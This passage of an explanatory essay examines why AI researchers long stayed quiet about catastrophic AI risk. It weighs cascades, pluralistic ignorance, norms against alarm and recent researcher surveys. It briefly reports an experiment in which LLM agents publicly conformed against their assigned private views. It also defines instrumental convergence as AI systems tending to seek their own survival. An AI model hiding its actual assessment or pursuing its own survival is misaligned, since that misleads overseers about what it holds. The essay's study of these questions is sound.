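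| Researchers who privately think the risk is probably serious | 0 | 70 |
| How many they believe think so | 0 | 20 |
| Speakers if everyone had to choose at once | 70 | 0 |
| Speakers after an anonymous poll of opinions comes out | 0 | 70 |

A researcher with only her own evidence should expect about 58 percent of her colleagues to share her worry, because her own case is a clue to theirs. If she guesses 20, something must have misled her, such as hearing a few confident dismissals and no warnings.

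People in the copying department also misjudge one another's evidence. Someone there with worrying evidence expects about 42 percent of her colleagues to have worrying evidence too, when 70 percent do. But she is right about what they have concluded. A survey meant to detect pluralistic ignorance therefore has to ask researchers what they have concluded and what they think their colleagues have concluded.

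The two silences also end differently. In the copying department, a modest public report about AI is enough to start people speaking again. The same report changes little in the guessing department, because 70 people there are already worried and need to learn that their colleagues are worried too. Pluralistic ignorance therefore explains a silence that outlasts years of alarming news about AI more easily than a cascade does.

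AI researchers fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance only if most of them were privately concerned and most thought their colleagues were not. A median estimate of 5 percent means that about half of those surveyed gave catastrophe at least that chance, but some of them may not consider 5 percent a serious concern, or may never have thought about the number again.

### Misjudging the majority

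In the classic study of this mistake, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students in 1993 how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students rated themselves a little above 5 on average and the average student at about 7. Since these students were a cross-section of the campus, the two averages should have been about the same.

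Prentice and Miller also followed students over a term and found that the men's own attitudes moved toward the norm they had imagined, while the women's did not. Pluralistic ignorance can turn into real agreement if people gradually adopt the view they wrongly attribute to everyone else. A survey of AI researchers taken after years of silence could therefore miss pluralistic ignorance that existed earlier.

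If the false belief affects behavior, correcting it should change behavior. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, assigned new students to one of two discussions, one about how students misjudge their peers' comfort with drinking and the other about making decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, students from the first discussion reported drinking less than students from the second. The study relied on self-reports, but both groups discussed alcohol, so talking about alcohol in general is less likely to explain the difference.

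Climate change is closer to the AI case because it is a scientific risk and the behavior being studied is talking about it. Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found in 2016 that people who were concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought others were unconcerned. Correcting the mistake made them more willing. They had expected to seem less competent if they discussed it, and fear of being disliked did not explain their reluctance. Reputational herding involves the same worry, but here it rests on a mistake about how concerned others are. However, people who are willing to talk may not do so, and a researcher whose colleagues control her career may face different pressures.

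The error can be large. In 2022, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber reported that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported various major climate policies, while Americans on average estimated that support at 37 to 43 percent. But Americans were guessing about millions of strangers. AI researchers can more easily find out what their colleagues think, because they meet at the same conferences and can read surveys of their field.

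Experiments with language models can measure the misperception directly, because the experimenter sets everyone's private opinion. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 AI agents in simulated discussions of a policy and gave 16 of them a private objection to it. Afterward, objectors running on GPT-4o guessed that 49 percent of the group opposed the policy, when 80 percent did. Those running on GPT-4o-mini guessed 66 percent, which is also too low but isn't pluralistic ignorance, because on average they still thought most of the group agreed with them.

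The experiment cannot settle whether human groups behave the same way. The agents' opinions came from a prompt, and they could not lose a job or a friend over anything they said. YS found that they still tended to conform without an instruction to fit in, but left the comparison with human groups to future work.

### The smoke-filled room

Much of the argument about AI draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two confederates posing as subjects and acting unconcerned. Other students sat in groups of three real subjects, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If each of these students had been as likely to report it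 as a student who was alone, someone would have done so in 98 percent of groups.

The 10 percent figure is the most striking, but it does not reflect pluralistic ignorance. A student who suspected a fire and thought the other two did not was right about them, because they were actors. Much like Carol, she faced two people who seemed to have the same evidence and had apparently decided it was nothing. Grace finds her inaction unsurprising, since people in groups normally share information and defer to each other to some extent.

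Pluralistic ignorance was possible only in the groups of three real subjects, and the results allow at least two explanations of how those groups behaved. Each student may have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire and stopped suspecting one. That would be close to a cascade, although the students did not decide one after another and each was watching people who were still undecided. Alternatively, each student may have kept suspecting a fire but hidden the suspicion to avoid looking foolish.

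The students' later accounts support the inference from calm. Those who had not reported the smoke all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley leaned toward the view that the presence of others changes how people interpret an ambiguous sign.

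But these accounts came from people who might not have wanted to admit sitting still in what they thought was a fire. Almost all of them also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between 75 and 10 percent. In a filmed rerun that Grace describes, a woman who stayed put said she had been looking for the slightest reaction from someone else and had needed prodding. She seems to have suspected something and waited for permission to act.

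An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists suggests that there may also have been another cause. Subjects heard a person in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who thought nobody else could hear it responded, on average, in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought others could. The subjects could not see one another, so they couldn't infer safety from calm faces and had little reason to worry about how they looked. They may have assumed that someone else would help. A researcher who assumes that other people are already dealing with AI risk could stay silent for the same reason, without misjudging anyone's opinion.

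To tell whether the students had changed their minds or were hiding their fear, an experimenter would have to interrupt them while the smoke was still coming in. The experimenter would then ask each student privately how likely a fire was, and how likely the other two thought it was. If all three said a fire was unlikely, they had been persuaded by each other's calm. If all three thought a fire was likely but believed the others did not, this would be pluralistic ignorance.

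### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky interpreted the smoke experiment as a case of people hiding their fear, and in 2017 he based an argument about AI on that interpretation. He began by asking why people will leave a building for an alarm when they would not leave for visible smoke, even though smoke is a better sign of fire because most alarms are false.

His answer is that the alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once an alarm has gone off, nobody loses face by walking out. On this view, the people sitting in the smoke are unsure about the fire, but they worry more about how the others would react.

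Yudkowsky then argued that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Skeptics can answer any impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about how close AGI was. Even the people who make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Prominent researchers had named signs that would convince them, such as knowing how to build AGI with their current tools. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who waited for those signs, or until it was socially safe to worry, would have waited too long to prepare.

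Yudkowsky illustrated the state of the field with an anecdote about a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them nodded along to the claim that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. He concluded that the earlier confidence had not come from any worked-out forecast.

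The audience saw apparent agreement, as it would in a case of pluralistic ignorance. But the two quiet panelists may have disagreed, been unsure or had nothing to add, and Yudkowsky does not say that he asked them. The panel was also discussing when AGI would arrive, and someone who expects it soon may not think it dangerous. The tentative answers suggest that people sounded surer in public than they were, but not that a majority privately disagreed with the panel.

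Another piece of Yudkowsky's evidence counts partly against pluralistic ignorance. In a survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2017, those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that people were giving the answers they thought they should give rather than real forecasts. If he was right, many researchers had no settled private opinion about the future of AI to hide.

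Common knowledge does help explain the timing of the silence. The 5 percent median came from that same 2016 survey, yet much of the silence lasted until 2023. In the guessing department, a poll ends the silence as soon as people read it, so the simple version of pluralistic ignorance works only if few researchers had read the survey or believed it. Yudkowsky's version could hold even if many had. A researcher who knows that her colleagues are worried may still hesitate if she suspects that they do not know this about one another and would therefore find her warning strange.

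### Grace's reply

Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubted that they need an alarm to free them from it, partly because alarms often fail to make people act. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors did not move even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in its restaurant. According to an evacuation expert whom Grace quotes, customers who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

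She thinks that when alarms do get people out, it is often for reasons unrelated to common knowledge. They wake people, and the noise is unbearable. In a school or dormitory, they also mean that someone in authority requires everyone to leave, so leaving doesn't signal fear. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own judgment. A worried AI researcher can likewise point to a striking new system or a survey of experts, and such evidence can help a little at a time.

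As an alternative, Grace describes a gradual escalation in which people test each other's concern before committing themselves. She once heard a very loud bang while standing in a city square with colleagues. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and moved on to other subjects, while she remained worried and discreetly looked it up on her phone. Grace grants that this was partly hidden fear, but she suspects that the jokes were also a way of finding out how worried the others were, and that a serious reply to one of them could have turned the conversation toward alarm.

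Her historical examples include the hole in the ozone layer and early experiments with recombinant DNA. In both cases, by her account, concern spread from a few worried people without any single moment that made it respectable. These examples show that embarrassment does not always keep people silent, but they cannot show how often it does, because a warning that nobody dared to give would leave little trace in the history of averted dangers.

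Both accounts can seem right because two groups with nearly identical opinions can behave in opposite ways, a point the sociologist Mark Granovetter made about riots in 1978. Suppose the 70 worried people in the guessing department differ in how many others they need to hear before they speak. One will speak without hearing anyone, one after hearing one person, one after hearing two, and so on up to 69. All 70 end up speaking, one after another, as Grace would expect. But if the person who needed to hear one speaker needs to hear two instead, only the first person speaks and the other 69 stay silent.

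An alarm could get a group past such a gap, but so could smaller measures. Grace suggests having people discuss a danger in pairs or small groups first, since raising a worry with one person is easier than raising it with a full auditorium, and two people who find they agree can then speak up together.

Grace also questioned whether fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle to leaving. She expects it would be just as hard to leave a quiet room because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window. She suggests, among other explanations, that walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, which is painful if nobody does. Suppose a person announces that she is leaving because she is unreasonably cautious. This should make leaving harder if she fears looking scared, but easier if she fears seeming to claim leadership. Grace expects it would be easier, based on her own experience.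 If Grace is right, a researcher might find it easier to mention her own worry about AI than to say that the field should change course.

Even if this milder account is right, the delay can do harm. Grace wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that by the time everyone was ready to act, it would be too late.

### When a cascade produces pluralistic ignorance

The two explanations are compatible. In 1999 Cristina Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui argued that cascades can help sustain norms that most people privately dislike. Jens Christian Bjerring, Jens Ulrik Hansen and Nikolaj Jang Lee Linding Pedersen argued in 2014 that even perfectly rational people can fall into pluralistic ignorance. They define it as a state in which everyone privately believes something, thinks the others believe the opposite, acts against their own belief, and treats the others' actions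 as strong evidence of what the others believe.

A small change to the worked example shows how a cascade could produce such a state. Suppose researchers know their own opinion of AI risk and are unsure only about their colleagues' opinions. A department is equally likely to be worried, with 70 percent of members privately considering the risk serious, or calm, with 30 percent doing so. Each researcher's own opinion is evidence about which kind of department she is in. A worried researcher speaks unless she thinks she is probably in a calm department, and researchers who are not worried never speak.

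Ann and Bob are not worried, so they stay silent. Carol is worried, but their silence makes her think it 70 percent likely that she is in a calm department, so she says nothing. Nobody after her speaks either. The arithmetic is the same as in the original cascade, but Carol's opinion of AI has not changed; she has only concluded that she is probably in the minority.

If a large department is worried, it has about an 18 percent chance of falling silent in this way. Each worried member will then expect 42 percent of her colleagues to agree with her, although 70 percent do. This is a cascade, because worried and unworried people behave identically, and it is also pluralistic ignorance.

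Carol knows that her own silence hides a worry, so she might wonder whether other people's silence does too. In this model she can take Ann's and Bob's silence as a sign that they weren't worried, because neither had yet seen anything that would make a worried person hold back. But nobody should draw any conclusion from the silence of those who came after her. Real people may not be so careful. A new student who acts relaxed to fit in will often take everyone else's relaxed manner at face value. If researchers make that mistake, each additional silent colleague will make them surer that they are alone in being worried.

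The combined explanation shares several of the cascade model's difficulties. It still requires people to choose in some order and to know that Ann and Bob considered the question. It also drops the premise that nobody has a reason to hide a view, since Carol would speak if she did not mind being in the minority.

The combined version helps explain why eminent researchers' public warnings in the 2010s did not set off many others. In the original cascade, a warning from someone well informed should have led others to speak again, because it was evidence about AI. In the combined version, Carol needs evidence about her colleagues, and a warning from a famous professor known for unusual opinions is little evidence of what the person in the next office thinks. A warning from an ordinary member of her own department would be better evidence, and by the model's arithmetic, one would be enough for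 the next worried person to speak.

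## Social norms against alarm as an alternative

Carol might learn that most of her department shares her worry and still say nothing, because she has seen colleagues roll their eyes at people who talk about AI catastrophe. In that case she judges her colleagues' views correctly but follows a rule against voicing alarm, because she expects others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't.

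### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough others follow it.
- They believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and perhaps would punish them if they didn't.

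Some people comply because of the second belief alone, since they regard the expectation as legitimate. Others comply only if they might be punished. Punishment for breaking a social norm is informal and ranges from gossip to ostracism.

The rule among AI researchers might be "do not make dramatic claims about the future of AI." A researcher under this norm keeps quiet because she believes that her colleagues do and that they would object if she didn't. If she stopped believing either, she would no longer want to comply. Someone who would keep quiet even if colleagues applauded warnings is following a personal standard instead.

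Bicchieri thinks groups need social norms where individual interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Hype fits this description. A bold prediction can bring one researcher attention and money, but if the prediction fails, the whole field loses credibility.

A rule that forbids something is hard to detect, because observers see only that nobody does it. Bicchieri argues that observers cannot tell whether a norm is the cause without finding out what people believe and expect. Her example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help they would have to repay. Their norm of returning favors shaped their behavior even though they avoided situations where they would have to follow it. AI researchers could similarly avoid the subject of the distant future so that no colleague had to object to what they said.

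### Signs of a rule among AI researchers

AI researchers had reason to distrust dramatic claims. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British universities lost their AI funding. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned fellow AI researchers that inflated expectations would cause an "AI winter," and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed a few years later. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers."

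The evidence from the 2010s is weaker. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars made worried people look silly, a mild informal punishment. People also distanced themselves from forecasters with a reputation for overexcitement, and some feared that talk of catastrophe would cost the field money. But these examples do not show that ordinary researchers lost jobs or grants by warning about AI, or that many expected to.

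They also leave it unclear what the rule prohibited. In 2017 Ng called AI "the new electricity," a dramatic claim about its future that became a popular slogan. If researchers had a rule, it seems to have prohibited alarm, or talk of superhuman machines, rather than dramatic claims in general. The AI winters do not explain a rule against alarm very well, because they followed a period of too much optimism.

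The pressure not to sound alarmed may have been general rather than specific to AI. If people everywhere hide fear to avoid embarrassment, as Grace tentatively accepts, AI researchers would be reluctant to sound scared even if their profession had no rule against it.

### Climate scientists and the side of least drama

Scientific restraint is better documented in climate science. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what later happened. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than models had predicted. Temperature projections were mostly about right, although the panel's first report had predicted too much warming.

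Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for less dramatic ones, because they value restraint and distrust emotion. They call this "erring on the side of least drama." They point out that simple caution should produce errors in both directions, whereas the scientists' errors were mostly underestimates.

One of their cases shows how a false alarm can harm those who raise it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspaper commentators accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that this was "Chicken Little research." A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell."

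In an interview with Brysse and colleagues, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many future climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones the IPCC published. Political attacks may explain some of this caution, but Brysse and colleagues point to similar behavior where politics played no part. In the 1980s some geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

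In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen relied on personal experience. A lawyer had challenged him in court to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level was likely to rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not immediately name one, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations. He also recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed to gain authority and do better at getting funding. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. Hansen admitted he could not see how to prove that scientists were holding back.

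These accounts make it plausible that a scientific profession can discourage alarm, but climate science is only loosely comparable to AI research. Climate scientists repeatedly warned governments about global warming through the IPCC, and the dispute is over whether the IPCC understated the danger. Many AI researchers never raised AI risk in public. The IPCC also has to reach consensus, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals, whereas an AI researcher in 2015 could speak without a group's agreement.

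Researchers can also compare climate projections with later measurements. No measurement can test a 5 percent estimate of catastrophe from AI, so there is no comparable record of AI researchers understating the risk. Even in climate science, an underestimate may have a technical cause. In 2007 the IPCC left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level figures because the available models could not predict them reliably.

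### When one person's change of heart spreads

A norm can silence people who privately reject it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on unexpected revolutions, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakable can therefore lose its support after a slight rise in visible opposition. Kuran calls hiding one's dislike preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly expressing a view one doesn't privately hold. A worried researcher who publicly calls AI risk nonsense is clearly doing this. One who says nothing is a milder case, but only if other people take her silence to mean she isn't worried.

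Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, some more than others. Someone therefore speaks if hiding her view is more unpleasant than the penalty for revealing it.

Suppose two departments have eight researchers each, all of them worried about AI. Speaking alone carries a penalty of 8 points, and the penalty falls by one point for each person who has already spoken. Each researcher feels some discomfort at hiding her worry and speaks once that discomfort is at least as large as the penalty.

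| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort of each researcher | 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Speakers at first | 0 | 0 |
| Speakers if one researcher's discomfort rises from 7 to 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Speakers if everyone's discomfort rises by 1 | 8 | 8 |

In Department A, each speaker prompts the next, as in Granovetter's account of riots, by lowering the penalty just enough. In Department B, the first speaker lowers the penalty to 7, but nobody else's discomfort is higher than 6, so no one joins her. The departments differ by one point in one person's private discomfort, and an outsider who saw only that both were silent could not have predicted in which one speaking out would spread.

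The field may have resembled Department B when eminent researchers gave their warnings in the 2010s. A warning from a professor with a secure job may also do little to lower the penalty a graduate student would face for giving one.

Unlike people in a cascade, the researchers in Department A never change their minds about the risk, and the only thing that changes is the social penalty for admitting they are worried.

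### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Kuran's account does not explain where the penalty for breaking a norm comes from if most people privately reject the norm. They may punish each other to look sincere. A person who complies only to fit in may worry that others can tell, and criticizing someone who breaks the norm makes her own compliance look genuine.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, used a computer simulation to test whether this could spread an unpopular norm. The simulation had 1,000 people, most often arranged on a grid where each watched eight neighbors. Five were true believers who always followed the norm and pressed others to follow it when too few did. The other 995 privately opposed it with varying strength. An opponent gave in if enough neighbors pressed her to comply, and under somewhat greater pressure she began to press others too. If three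 of her eight neighbors were enforcing the norm and none were resisting it, she had about a two-thirds chance of joining in.

When the five believers were neighbors, the norm could spread through the whole population, and the believers no longer needed to enforce it because the opponents did. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop the spread. But the norm failed to spread when the five believers were scattered at random. It also failed when everyone could see everyone else, unless believers made up about a third of the population. Replacing more than a tenth of the local ties with random long-distance ones also stopped the spread, because people could then see more accurately how little support the norm had.

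In one version, people who had enforced the norm long enough came to believe in it. Surprisingly, the norm then collapsed, because these converts no longer had to prove their sincerity and stopped pressing their neighbors. Eventually two-thirds of the population refused to comply.

The simulation does not fit AI researchers well. They read one another's papers and meet at large international conferences, so their field looks more like the connected populations in which the norm fails. The simulation applies better if researchers care mainly about a few people nearby, such as a supervisor, a department head and the colleagues likely to review their work.

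Centola and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no empirical study clearly favoring this mechanism over herding or over imaginary pressure from people who would not really punish anyone. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, then looked for it in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three samples of nonalcoholic wine, two of them identical and the third containing vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings from four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by computer. These tasters rated one of the identical wines far above the other, which they rated below even the sample with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who came after the student, dissented and rated the identical wines equally.

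The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, some publicly and some anonymously. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the conformists when grading publicly but above them when grading anonymously. Students who had not gone along favored the dissenter in both conditions.

A second experiment with 76 students replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, presented as the work of a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average grade between C and D, while those who rated it publicly after four people had praised it gave it about a B minus. Students who had joined in the praise again favored fellow conformists over a lone critic when grading them publicly, but graded both about the same in private. According to Willer and colleagues, a third experiment showed that enforcing a norm makes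 a person's support for it look genuine.

In the wine experiment, 27 of the 51 students whose data remained preferred the majority's favorite, but 11 preferred the wine identical to it. Some of the 27 may therefore have honestly but mistakenly tasted a difference rather than given in to pressure. The gap between public and private grades is harder to dismiss, because Willer and colleagues randomly assigned students to the two conditions.

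In an earlier pilot, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine itself, and students did not go along. People may therefore have to doubt their own judgment before they will enforce a view they don't hold, at least when the pressure is mild. In the 2010s, catastrophic risk was uncertain enough that AI researchers could easily doubt their own judgment about it. A worried researcher who had kept quiet for years might have mocked a colleague's warning to make her own calm look sincere. If many did this, their public dismissals would have made the field look less worried than it was.

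### Correcting people's beliefs about their peers

Norms and pluralistic ignorance can produce the same silence. One way to help distinguish them is to tell everyone what their colleagues really think and see whether the silence ends.

In the guessing department, an anonymous poll was enough to make all 70 worried researchers speak. If the other 30 included ten people who control hiring and promotion and think less of anyone who talks about catastrophe, the 70 would still learn from the poll that they are a majority, but the poll wouldn't change what those ten people do. Willer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that an unpopular norm that depends on herding or pluralistic ignorance is likely to collapse when accurate information comes out, but that real sanctions can make an unpopular norm surprisingly stable.

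Besides a poll about AI risk, the test needs a poll on whether colleagues disapprove of people who speak out. Bicchieri's definition requires only that people believe others disapprove, and that belief can also be wrong. She describes how Muslim women who dislike wearing a veil may take other women's compliance as a sign of religious conviction and conclude that everyone expects them to comply. Similarly, a researcher might know that her colleagues are worried about AI but wrongly think that they object to public warnings.

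| Why worried researchers keep quiet | After a poll on how worried colleagues are | After a poll on whether colleagues disapprove of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They wrongly think few colleagues are worried | Silence ends | Silence may continue |
| They wrongly think colleagues disapprove of warnings | Silence may continue | Silence ends |
| Colleagues with power over them do disapprove | Silence continues | Silence continues |

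Researchers who were not worried would also stay silent, so the test works only where anonymous answers reveal private concern. Even then, a poll might not end the kind of enforcement that Willer and colleagues studied, because it shows how many people are privately worried but not which ones. Each researcher could still hope to pass for a sincere skeptic.

Hansen quotes a remark that comes close to a natural version of the test. In 1989, scientists at a climate conference told a reporter that in a secret ballot, most of those present would say greenhouse warming had probably arrived. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves." These scientists seem to have known roughly what their colleagues believed and were still reluctant to say it publicly. This fits a norm against alarm better than it fits pluralistic ignorance, though they may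 have thought "probably" was not certain enough for testimony to Congress.

The 2016 survey was a rough first poll of AI researchers. It asked about the odds of catastrophe, so its results could not show researchers whether they were wrong about what their colleagues would think of a public warning. The silence that continued after the survey is therefore only weak evidence of real disapproval.

### Two objections

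A norm against alarm is easy to invent after the fact. A writer can explain near-total silence by saying the norm was strong, and explain a few eminent professors speaking out by saying they were too secure to punish. Because the explanation fits both outcomes, it does not predict which one will occur.

Anyone proposing a norm against alarm should say who would have disapproved, of what, and how they would have shown it. The best evidence would date from the time, such as referee reports, hiring discussions, or a 2015 survey asking researchers how colleagues would react to a public warning. Later memories are less reliable, because people who failed to give a warning have a reason to remember being under pressure. If the norm existed, researchers should also have spoken more freely after leaving the group that enforced it, for instance by retiring or by joining an organization where worry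 was respectable. Models of reputation for ability predict this too, but under a norm against alarm, colleagues would disapprove of a warning even from someone whose competence nobody doubted.

The other objection is that restraint may be good scientific practice. Brysse and colleagues agree that putting the burden of proof on new claims is probably good overall, because it protects science from fads. Hansen calls reticence "fine for IPCC" and says it helps make the panel's conclusions authoritative. A careful AI researcher in the 2010s could likewise have stayed quiet because she thought the evidence was too weak, without fearing her colleagues.

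Brysse and colleagues reply that the usual standard of proof can do harm when delay is dangerous. Scientists often require 95 percent confidence before they announce an effect, which makes sense if a false claim is much worse than a missed discovery. But if failing to warn of a real danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified whenever the danger is more than about 9 percent likely. At the survey median of 5 percent, a warning is justified if silence about a real danger would be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Human extinction would easily meet that condition, although a false alarm can also make people less likely to believe the next warning, as NASA's critics said in 1992.

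A sound standard of evidence should also apply to people who say there is nothing to worry about. In 2015 nobody had strong evidence that advanced AI would be safe, so a field that applied the standard evenly would have been as wary of confident dismissals as of confident warnings. If researchers objected only to the warnings, they were discouraging alarm rather than overconfidence.

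## What surveys and events since 2023 show

AI researchers who kept quiet about severe risk may not have been worried about it. This is a simpler explanation than cascades, reputational herding, pluralistic ignorance or a norm against alarm. Some researchers may have judged the danger small, and others may never have looked at the arguments closely enough to form a view.

| Account | Private concern among silent researchers | Beliefs about peers | Gap between anonymous and public statements | Effect of new public information about AI |
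|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Low, because they trust other people's silence | Right about what peers have concluded | Little or none | Modest news starts people speaking |
| Reputational herding | Low or high | Right or wrong, since evaluators' views matter more | Usually large | Little, until evaluators change their minds |
| Pluralistic ignorance | High among most | They think few peers share their worry | Large | Little, because they need news about their peers |
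| Norm against alarm | High among at least some | They expect disapproval, rightly or wrongly | Large | Little, until the disapproval fades |
| Sincere lack of concern | Low, or no settled view | Mostly right | None | People speak once the news convinces them |

The first and last rows are hard to tell apart, because in both cases a silent researcher gives a low estimate even in confidence. An interviewer could distinguish them by also asking for an estimate that ignores what colleagues seem to think. Carol would then give a higher figure, because her own evidence is worrying, while a sincerely unconcerned researcher would give the same low figure again. None of the surveys below asked for both estimates.

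### Private concern

AI Impacts, the group Grace writes for, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2024 results were still to come, so the latest known results are from 2023. That year the group contacted about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. The median in 2016 was also 5 percent.

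Many researchers are more worried than the median survey answer suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to one version of the question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The lower half of those researchers answered 5 percent or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27 percent. The silence of people with estimates like these most needs explaining.

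Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts about their beliefs rather than their probability estimates. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up only 9 percent of the sample, so roughly three-quarters of everyone else must have agreed. But 43 percent thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, so agreeing with the first statement is a weak sign of personal worry.

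Many of the experts Field surveyed did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want) or knew only its name. Sixty-three percent were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

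Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to call the risks overstated. This fits the version of the fifth account in which silent researchers had not encountered the arguments. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion, and the causation may partly run the other way, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short text, and their views barely changed. Only 87 people got that far, divided among four texts, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

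The survey from University College London gives the fifth account more support. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which ran in June and July 2024, a year after the extinction statement. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk and 4.0 percent named alignment and control. More researchers named each of malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Adding every answer about disempowerment, advanced AI or unspecified safety fears brings the total for risks of this kind to 12 percent at most. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

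### Why the surveys seem to disagree

A researcher can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and that it will almost certainly flood elections with false stories. She would answer "5 percent" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, and "misinformation" when O'Donovan and colleagues ask what worries her most. Both answers are honest, because the second question asks for her greatest worry, not how likely she thinks extinction is.

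The second measurement is probably more useful for explaining silence, because people who talk about AI in public unprompted tend to raise what is uppermost in their minds. Answers to the question also appeared without names, so people could reveal a hidden worry at no risk. If most researchers had been suppressing a strong fear of catastrophe because of their colleagues, far more than 3.4 percent should have mentioned it. However, a fear that ranked second or third would not show up, and answers from 2024 cannot establish what researchers would have written in 2015.

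The two surveys also reached different people. O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently written preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects. They analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in leading AI venues, paid them, and heard from 15 percent. Either result could be off if the many people missing from each survey think differently from those who answered.

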